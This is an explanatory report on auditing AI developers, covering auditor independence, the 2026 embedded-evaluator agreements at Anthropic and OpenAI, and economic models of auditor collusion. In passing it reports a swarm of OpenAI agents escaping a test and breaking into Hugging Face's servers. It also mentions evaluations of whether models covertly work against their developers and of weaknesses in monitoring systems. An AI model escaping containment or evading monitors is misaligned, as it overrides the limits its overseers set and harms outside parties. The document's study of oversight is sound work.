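# Auditing the AI auditors: collusion, leniency and second-level oversight

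## AI audits and the case for a second level of oversight

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it (the developer), against a stated claim or standard. A developer might claim that its newest model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, or that nobody can copy the model out of its data centre unnoticed. An outside organisation, the auditor, tests the claim and reports the result. Governments, customers and insurers that cannot run the tests themselves rely on the report, but they have little means of telling a careful report from a careless or purchased one. One response is to add a second level of oversight, in which an overseer registers, licenses, inspects or punishes auditors. Auditors of US-listed companies have answered to such an overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but auditors of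 AI developers had none at the start of 2026.

### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of what an AI audit should cover. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI developers. The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best in the world. Auditors would examine a company's models, the safeguards around them, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and its computing hardware and how the company uses it. They would also examine governance: who decides on a release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff cut corners.

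An auditor who examines only one part of an AI company can assess that part correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms. A developer runs many models at once, so a clean result for its best-known product does not show what a less guarded internal version can do. Small changes to a filter or a connected tool can make last month's result obsolete. A company may also protect its public service well but its servers poorly, and a thief who steals the model from those servers gets it without its safeguards.

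Audits differ in depth as well as scope. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels". At the lowest, an auditor spends weeks or a few months on one system, accepts most of the developer's statements without verifying them, and cannot detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and they considered this level the most advanced practice at the time. The two highest levels, which aim to rule out deception, were not yet feasible.

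### First-, second- and third-party audits

A first-party audit is one that a company's own staff carry out. The terms "second-party" and "third-party" are used inconsistently, even in two 2022 papers that Deborah Raji co-wrote. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls an audit second-party if a contractor performs it and third-party only if the auditor has no contract with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows the older convention of other industries, in which a second party is a customer or someone the customer hires, and a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit.

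The choice of definition changes how nearly everyone in the field is classified. A research organisation that tests a model under an agreement with the developer is a second party by the stricter definition and a third party by the looser one. The news organisation ProPublica showed that a commercial risk score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. This makes it a clear example of a third-party auditor by the stricter definition, but by the older convention its work is not an audit.

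Companies have an interest in calling their audits "third-party". Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study of its product as a "third-party audit" although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. According to Raji and colleagues, an audit, whatever it is called, may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company did itself if the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little has to happen after the report.

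### The public, the overseer, the auditor and the developer

An overseer adds a fourth party to the chain of developer, auditor and public. The public cannot directly find out what it wants to know about the developer, so it depends on the auditor and the overseer.

| Party | What it wants | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Public (users, customers, insurers, legislators) | To know whether the developer's claims are true | The published report, often only a summary, and any incidents that come to light |
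| Overseer | Reliable audits, but also its own budget, standing and quiet | The auditor's reports and, where it has the power, the auditor's files |
| Auditor | Accurate findings and a name for them, but also fees, access and future work | Whatever the developer shows it, and what its own tests bring out |
| Developer | To release products and have its claims believed | Nearly everything about its own systems, except problems nobody has looked for |

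A developer has some reasons to want a strict audit. It can catch a fault before it causes an expensive accident, and it can persuade a hesitant customer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practice of the large developers, treats outside assessments as a way to confirm or supplement internal teams' work. But a favourable report helps sell the product whether or not the claim it supports is true, and the developer controls much of what the auditor sees. That control extends even to the embedded evaluators, auditors' staff working inside the company, that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in 2026. At OpenAI, none of them can read the internal Slack messages, according to a researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

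An overseer is usually even further removed from the AI system than the auditor is. It can check an auditor's report against the auditor's notes, but it cannot check the notes against the system unless it also has the right to demand access from the developer.

### Four causes of a wrong clean report

An audit failure is a clean report on a developer that did not deserve one. The standard definition of audit quality in financial auditing research is the probability that an auditor both finds a serious problem and reports it. If *d* is the chance of finding the problem and *r* is the chance of reporting it once found, then quality is *d* × *r*. An auditor who finds eight problems in ten and reports half of them has a quality of 0.4, as does one who finds five in ten and reports four of those five. The public gets the same number of warnings from each, but the first auditor mainly needs to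 report more of what it finds, while the second mainly needs to find more.

Auditors can miss a problem because they lack access to the evidence or methods that would detect it. Among the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked access they needed to data or technical parts of the system; no first-party auditor reported this. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose audits missed several major violations, in part because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Methods are also a limit because AI systems change faster than the techniques for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The remedy is wider access and better tools, which fining the auditor would not provide.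 Where a developer refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

**The auditor did not look hard enough.** Testing costs money, and readers of the report cannot see how much testing the auditor did. Auditors can also miss problems by asking too narrow a question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face-recognition systems for years without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. After outside researchers forced the issue, the systems were found to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. The institute ran the tests itself, so lack of access can hardly have been the obstacle. It helps to have a minimum standard of work, records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and some chance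 that someone will.

An auditor is lenient when it judges a problem more mildly than the evidence warrants, which can happen without any deal with the developer. The auditor may have come to like the people it inspects, or may doubt its own finding when a confident engineer disputes it. Raji and colleagues cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors is the usual remedy, but a new auditor must learn the company from scratch, and the evidence that rotation improves audits is mixed. Waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer also address familiarity, as does publishing the developer's objections next to the finding so that readers can see what changed and why.

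An auditor colludes with a developer when the developer rewards it for hiding a problem. The reward, called a side payment, can be a fee, a future contract, continued access or a job, and nobody has to offer it explicitly. Car owners, for example, tend not to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car, and stations with more opportunity to sell those owners other services passed more cars that should have failed. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when the fee must not depend on the result, the auditor may still suspect that the next engagement does. Preventing collusion requires either taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the developer or making the expected penalty larger than anything the developer can offer.

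Leniency is hard to distinguish from collusion because an overseer who finds a softened conclusion in a file can seldom prove what the auditor hoped to gain by it. It is easier to tell whether the auditor failed to find a problem or failed to report it, and knowing this rules out some remedies. Paying auditors from a common fund will not help them find a model the developer keeps hidden, and full access does little good if the auditor expects to lose its largest client by reporting what it finds.

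### The field scan of 2022 and what has changed

Researchers asked who oversees auditors well before frontier AI developers gave any auditors access. In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published "Who Audits the Auditors?", the first broad survey of the field, now mainly of historical interest. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithmic audits, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Most of the audits examined bias in systems used for decisions such as hiring and credit.

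The researchers found hardly any shared standards. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and four of the 43 they asked for documentation supplied a link to any results. The head of internal audit at a social media company told them there were "literally no standards". The sample was small and mostly American. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, so the 7% represents at most four people. Sampling is a less likely explanation for the near-absence of published results, since many auditors attributed it to confidentiality agreements with their clients.

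Respondents supported audits much more strongly than oversight of auditors. About 95% thought the law should require audits, but they ranked formal accreditation of auditors and a central oversight body among the bottom three of 13 possible regulatory measures, and about half put accreditation last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended considering accreditation, but acknowledged that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude the journalists and community groups who had exposed some of the worst systems.

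Since then the debate's focus has moved from hiring software to the largest AI developers, and demand for outside checks has spread. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists state laws, federal bills, executive action and calls from industry. Some would have private organisations certify models, while others would set up a single testing body or place evaluators inside the companies. The field also has a first written standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators of frontier AI to disclose financial dependence and other conflicts of interest.

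Auditors' working conditions have changed less. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 still had the same access as ordinary users, and those with more access worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) repeats the complaint that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, but it relies on field scans from 2022 to 2025 rather than a new count.

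Opinion on supervising the auditors has shifted more clearly. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends both an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The question reached the business press in November 2026 with Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and so has a stake in the answer. Later that month, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who would license the auditors and who would pay them as open questions for the next Congress.

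### Forms of second-level oversight

Registration is the lightest form of second-level oversight. Auditors register and declare their owners, clients and conflicts of interest, and the overseer can remove them from the register. This tells the overseer who is working in the field and for whom, but nothing about the quality of any particular audit.

Licensing, or accreditation, adds conditions of entry such as training, staff or internal controls. Other industries rely on it heavily. Raji and colleagues compared ten third-party audit regimes in the United States, from children's products to nursing homes. In six of them, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. All six require accreditation, but only two require auditors to rotate. Licensing excludes incompetent auditors more reliably than compromised ones, because a skilled auditor can still be lenient.

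Under peer review, one auditor examines another's work. The reviewer knows the methods, which is valuable in a field with few experts. But it may expect the other firm to review it later, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

In an inspection, the overseer's own staff select completed audits and read the files. They can see that an auditor skipped a test, or that a finding in the draft was missing from the final report, but they depend on what the auditor wrote down.

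Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor could repeat an audit with equivalent access and compare conclusions. A re-audit is the most expensive form of second-level oversight, and the only one that does not rely on the original auditor's records. The second auditor can catch tests that the original auditor skipped and findings that it dropped. Equivalent access keeps the comparison fair, but it also means that the second auditor will probably miss whatever the developer withheld from both.

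## How AI auditors come to depend on the developers they audit

An AI developer controls most of what an auditor needs: access to unreleased models, permission to publish, often the fee, and sometimes the next job. Any of these can become a side payment if the auditor expects more of it after a mild report or less after a harsh one. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reached a series of agreements with outside auditors. Those agreements and the auditors' own statements establish that the auditors depend on the developers, but nobody has shown that an auditor of either company made a deal to hide a finding.

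Both developers were under pressure when they made the agreements. OpenAI disclosed in July that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed the same day, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

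NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's agreements of 16 November and quotes the announcements at length. Mother Jones adds details, as does ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

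| Developer and auditor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow | Only with Anthropic's approval |
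| Anthropic, Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, model behaviour | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six staff for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems that monitor models | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
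| OpenAI, Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

### Payment

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The consulting company's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A developer that pays its auditor can enlarge the contract, renew it or let it lapse in response to the auditor's reports, without giving that as the reason. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses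 and governments adopt AI, so it could lose other work if it wrote a damaging report on a leading model. But the deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture will work for other developers too, and an auditor with several clients depends less on each of them.

Anthropic defended direct payment for now by citing the urgency of the work, but said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool the money. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she compares direct payment to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating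 they wanted.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, takes no fees from developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and planned to use its own funds at Anthropic. Foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute support it, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR can afford to refuse developers' money, as its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

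METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its rule was once looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Developers still contribute free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR makes "significant" use of them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR's costs would rise but its income would not change.

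Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The refusal counts in its favour, because a purchase would have ended its independence from OpenAI. However, its new assignment looks to Mowshowitz much like contract work. The findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Leniency is less of a danger there than in a public report, because engineers who want to fix a fault need to hear about it, but the public also learns less.

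### Access

Even an auditor that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, a member of METR's technical staff, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs want to keep working with them. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on auditors, quoted evaluators as telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

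Saurous was describing his own line of work, while Bauer-Kahan was repeating what unnamed people had told her. Neither identified a specific finding that an auditor left out. But both accounts describe the same mechanism, in which an auditor's uncertainty about being invited back is enough to create pressure, even without a threat from the developer.

Anthropic sorts auditors into three tiers. Auditors in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third also get access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, when it will already have read SecureBio's judgement of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic says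 that new evaluators first need to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship, which is a fair reason to start small. But SecureBio still has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, even if Anthropic would never hold a harsh one against it.

METR's record suggests that auditors do not necessarily lose access when they publish harsh reviews. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research. METR publicly disagreed in May in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which relied on non-public material from Anthropic. It did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR also published new vulnerabilities that its staff had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Anthropic still gave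 six METR employees the widest access it has granted to any auditor in October.

This is good evidence that dependent auditors don't always stay silent, but it comes from one unusually secure auditor. METR is well known and has cash reserves, and people would have noticed if Anthropic had shut it out. A small firm with one large client would take a greater risk by publishing the same sentence.

OpenAI gave its auditors narrower access than Altman's promise of "employee-like access" had suggested. The company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Instead, it will examine a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, though it can set its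 own priorities within that run.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, accepted similar boundaries. OpenAI may withhold information from it if sharing is technically infeasible or would compromise security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information could be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That last restriction is useful, but only OpenAI can see what it has withheld, so Apollo will find it difficult to dispute the stated reason. OpenAI said in a story by the US broadcaster NPR, republished by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

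Developers can also give auditors access late. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate on its premises for two days. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the visit grew to six days over three trips. The investigators received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last trip, after they had noticed gaps in the data. An auditor more anxious to please the developer might not have asked about the gaps.

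### The choice of auditors and the people they may talk to

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who audits them, so a developer that dislikes one auditor's work can choose another next time. The voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures, but it doesn't specify who should do the evaluating or how. A panel that California's governor convened has suggested that state officials could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them.

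Developers can also have a say in which individuals audit them. In many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the visiting team, according to Mother Jones. Developers and auditors have also discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Both measures would reduce the risk that secrets reach a competitor. But an observer can make interviews less frank, and an evaluator who may work inside only one developer at a time has more to lose by falling out with it.

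Anthropic has accepted part of this leakage risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that its six METR evaluators may also work for other companies, so Anthropic generally does not tell them the architecture of its models. They also work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues cannot see their work. This separation protects Anthropic's information, but it leaves the team with fewer colleagues who could challenge a lenient conclusion.

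The two developers differ most on conversations with staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on risk. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom the company has authorised. Apollo may suggest names, and OpenAI says that its assessors can ask to speak to others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would therefore have to accept that the company will hear of the contact.

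A developer that chooses whom the auditor interviews can lower the chance that the auditor finds a problem, so even an honest auditor may give it a clean report. METR therefore proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A public dispute over who may talk to auditors began in early October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the incident.

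Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

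Wang gave a different reason. She wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said that she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It told NPR, in a story republished by KJZZ, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not confined to their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not publish details, and METR declined to comment.

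The public record does not settle whether OpenAI enforced its confidentiality rules against people who had broken them, as it says, or punished two of the researchers for helping an auditor, as the researchers say. Colleagues who stayed cannot tell either. The researchers warned that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and an engineer who does not know what contact is permitted has good reason to tell an auditor less. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull away from METR, but about six weeks later it announced METR as one of its four assessors.

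### Control over publication

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people Reuters did not name. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind developers already use, that bars auditors from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

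Developers have good reasons for confidentiality. An evaluator who has learned how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercial secrets. Technology companies typically impose the same restrictions on other firms they work with. Auditors also need to guard information, since no developer would give a careless auditor access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which cover developers' secrets as well as METR's funding and its relationships with developers.

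Apollo Research argues that confidentiality and credibility can support each other. A developer cannot prove a claim about its training methods without revealing them, but an outside auditor can examine the methods in private and publish only the conclusion. The argument works as long as readers trust the auditor. They cannot check the evidence themselves, so the auditor's independence matters more when the auditor is allowed to disclose less.

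The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, how a developer trained a model may be valuable to a competitor and may also explain why the model deceives its users. What the public learns then depends on the rules on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

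Apollo also agreed not to publish anything it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was out of action for a week during training. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that readers may learn that information is missing without learning what it is.

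The report on the Hugging Face attack gives the clearest sign that dependence has influenced a published text. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it, and METR and Redwood revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, praised the access they eventually had and stood by their findings. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

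That is not collusion, because neither organisation described an offer or a deal and both volunteered the information. Both said they worried about whether developers would admit investigators in future, which is a public concern as well as a private one. The report was not a whitewash either, since much of what the public knows about the scale of the attack comes from it. It may have been lenient in places, but a reader would need the unredacted material and the earlier drafts to find out.

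### Jobs, donors and the Evaluator Forum's letter

Auditors and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, and developers pay more. Barnes said "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies was one reason METR found it hard to hire. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason not to offend it, whatever their current employer's policy on fees.

Evaluators have proposed their own rules for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. More than 100 researchers signed at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. The signatories want developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. At a minimum, they say, a frontier AI company should not own or govern an evaluator, have other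 significant business with it, or make any payment or other reward depend on its findings. They also want evaluators to control their findings, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and be protected from retaliation. They ask developers to admit several groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to these conditions. SecureBio's does not, because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, and OpenAI's four agreements fall short on access. The minimum conditions would allow Accenture's direct fee as long as it does not depend on the findings, but they would not solve the problem of the next contract, which Brundage and colleagues pointed out.

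Critics have asked whether the Forum's own members meet its standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His examples include Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

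Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest to the Forum's members. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks people would not accept such ties if the companies were oil or tobacco producers, even if the money passed through a charity before reaching the evaluator. He is concerned with public trust in the structure and does not accuse any individual of slanting a report.

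The map is nevertheless weak evidence of leniency. A developer could reward a lenient evaluator with a job, but Hedley moved from a developer to an evaluator, and Dattani's two posts were both with evaluators. The donors' influence is also hard to predict. METR's stated ban on donations covers employees of frontier companies but not investors, so a donor with a stake in Anthropic could in principle prefer gentle findings about it. But a donor who gives because he fears AI could prefer alarming ones. Testing whether funding sways auditors, and in which direction, would require comparing how auditors with different funders judged the same model.

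## Why a supervisor colludes with the party it supervises

Economists have studied since the 1980s why a supervisor would side with the party it supervises. Jean Tirole set out the standard model in a 1986 article. In the model, a principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports to the principal on the agent's work. In an AI audit, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor.

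### Tirole's model of principal, supervisor and agent

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper that preceded the article, uses the example of a production engineer who checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. The factory owner sees only that the pieces arrive. If the owner can also see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed wage keeps the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the number of faults the engineer reports.

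The arrangement breaks down if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, because both then do best if the engineer reports few faults and they share the extra pay. This is an extreme case, in which the engineer can fake a clean sample and the owner never learns anything else about quality. No contract can then make the engineer report truthfully, so the owner gains nothing by hiring an engineer.

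A supervisor is more useful when the evidence is "hard", meaning that the supervisor can hide it but cannot forge it. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) restates a simple version of this case that Tirole published in 1992. A buyer wants one unit of a good from a producer whose cost is, say, either 200 or 300. The producer knows which, but the buyer does not. Without a supervisor, the buyer always pays 300, because a high-cost producer would refuse less. A low-cost producer therefore makes a profit of 100.

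The buyer then hires a supervisor. If the producer's cost is low, the supervisor sometimes finds proof of it. If the cost is high, the supervisor always finds nothing. The producer knows what the supervisor has found. The buyer announces what each of them will receive for each possible report. The supervisor and the producer can then make a secret deal before the supervisor reports. Proof of a low cost would lower the price to 200 and end the producer's profit, so the producer will pay the supervisor up to 100 to hide it.

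The buyer can't simply punish a supervisor who reports nothing, because an honest supervisor often finds nothing. AI audits have the same problem. Suppose an auditor has saved a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon. If others can rerun the test, the auditor would have trouble faking such a transcript, but it could easily leave a real one out of its report. Readers would then see the same clean report as if the test had found nothing.

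### How much honest reporting has to pay

Let *G* be the value to the developer of having a finding hidden, such as the sales it would lose while repairing the model. If the developer gives up an amount *t* in a side payment, the auditor gains *kt*, where *k* is the share of the payment's value that reaches the auditor. The developer will not give up more than *G*, so its best offer is worth *kG* to the auditor.

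Let *R* be the amount by which the auditor is better off reporting the finding than hiding it, before any side payment. The auditor reports honestly only if

*R* ≥ *kG*.

If *G* is 100 and *k* is 0.3, the auditor has to earn at least 30 more for honesty than for silence. If the reward is 20, the auditor would accept any payment above about 67 and the developer would gain from any payment below 100, so they could agree on an amount in between. If the reward is 30, the auditor would want at least 100, which leaves the developer no gain. A flat fee of any size fails the test because the auditor receives it either way, so *R* is zero.

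In the buyer's case, each proof that an honest supervisor reports saves 100. A supervisor who might collude saves only 70, because the buyer has to pay the supervisor 30 to report it. If *k* were 1, the reward would equal the entire saving. In this version of the model, supervision is worth paying for only because side payments lose some of their value in transfer.

The harm that an AI audit prevents can be much larger than *G*, so an expensive reward may still be worth paying for the public. But *G* can also be very large compared with an auditor's income. If a finding would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, a *k* of 0.3 means that the auditor has to be $30 million better off reporting it than hiding it. That is 50 to 100 times what Brundage and colleagues estimated for an audit at their lowest level of assurance. No one has proposed a bonus of that size, but *R* also includes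 the auditor's reputation with other clients and any penalty the auditor expects for hiding the finding.

The condition covers what a supervisor reports, but not whether it monitors in the first place. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from an earlier deal to stop monitoring. They conclude that the principal can ignore the second kind if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. Deep AI audits are expensive, so a developer might well prefer to pay the auditor to accept a narrow test plan. The auditor would save the expense of testing, and its files would contain no suppressed finding.

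Bonuses for findings also lose their effect when there is little to find. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model of two AI programs, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to check the answers. Stronger penalties make the solver behave better, which gives the checker less reason to check. Similarly, a human auditor offered a bonus of 30 per finding would profit from a test that costs 3 only if the chance of finding something were above 10%. To get auditors to test for rare but catastrophic faults, someone would have to pay for the testing itself.

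### What raises and lowers the value of a side payment

A cash bribe is an inefficient way to reward an auditor. Both sides have to conceal it, exposure could ruin them, and no court will enforce the bargain. Tirole expected most hidden payments to take other forms, which can have a much higher *k*.

A follow-up contract is legal and needs no concealment. Suppose a developer pays an auditor 100 for another assignment, on which the auditor makes a profit of 30. If the developer has no use for the work, it has spent 100 to deliver a benefit of 30, and *k* is 0.3. If it needed the work anyway and could have bought it elsewhere for 95, the favour costs it only 5, while the auditor still gains 30. *k* is then 6, above the model's limit of 1.

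Jobs work in a similar way, since a developer that is short of specialists loses little by hiring one who has been helpful. Giving an auditor access to unreleased models takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks, but the access may be worth much more than that to the auditor. The main limit on such favours is that a developer has only so many contracts, posts and models to offer, whereas it can always add to a cash bribe.

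*k* falls when rules make favours harder to deliver. A waiting period before an evaluator may join a developer makes the job less certain and less valuable. If someone other than the developer assigns auditors, the developer can no longer promise the next contract. Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, and he saw this as a reason for organisations to use outside consultants and for governments to move civil servants between posts. Baliga suggests, more speculatively, that collusion becomes harder as more people share the information, which would make a finding harder to suppress if three auditors knew it than if only one engineer did.

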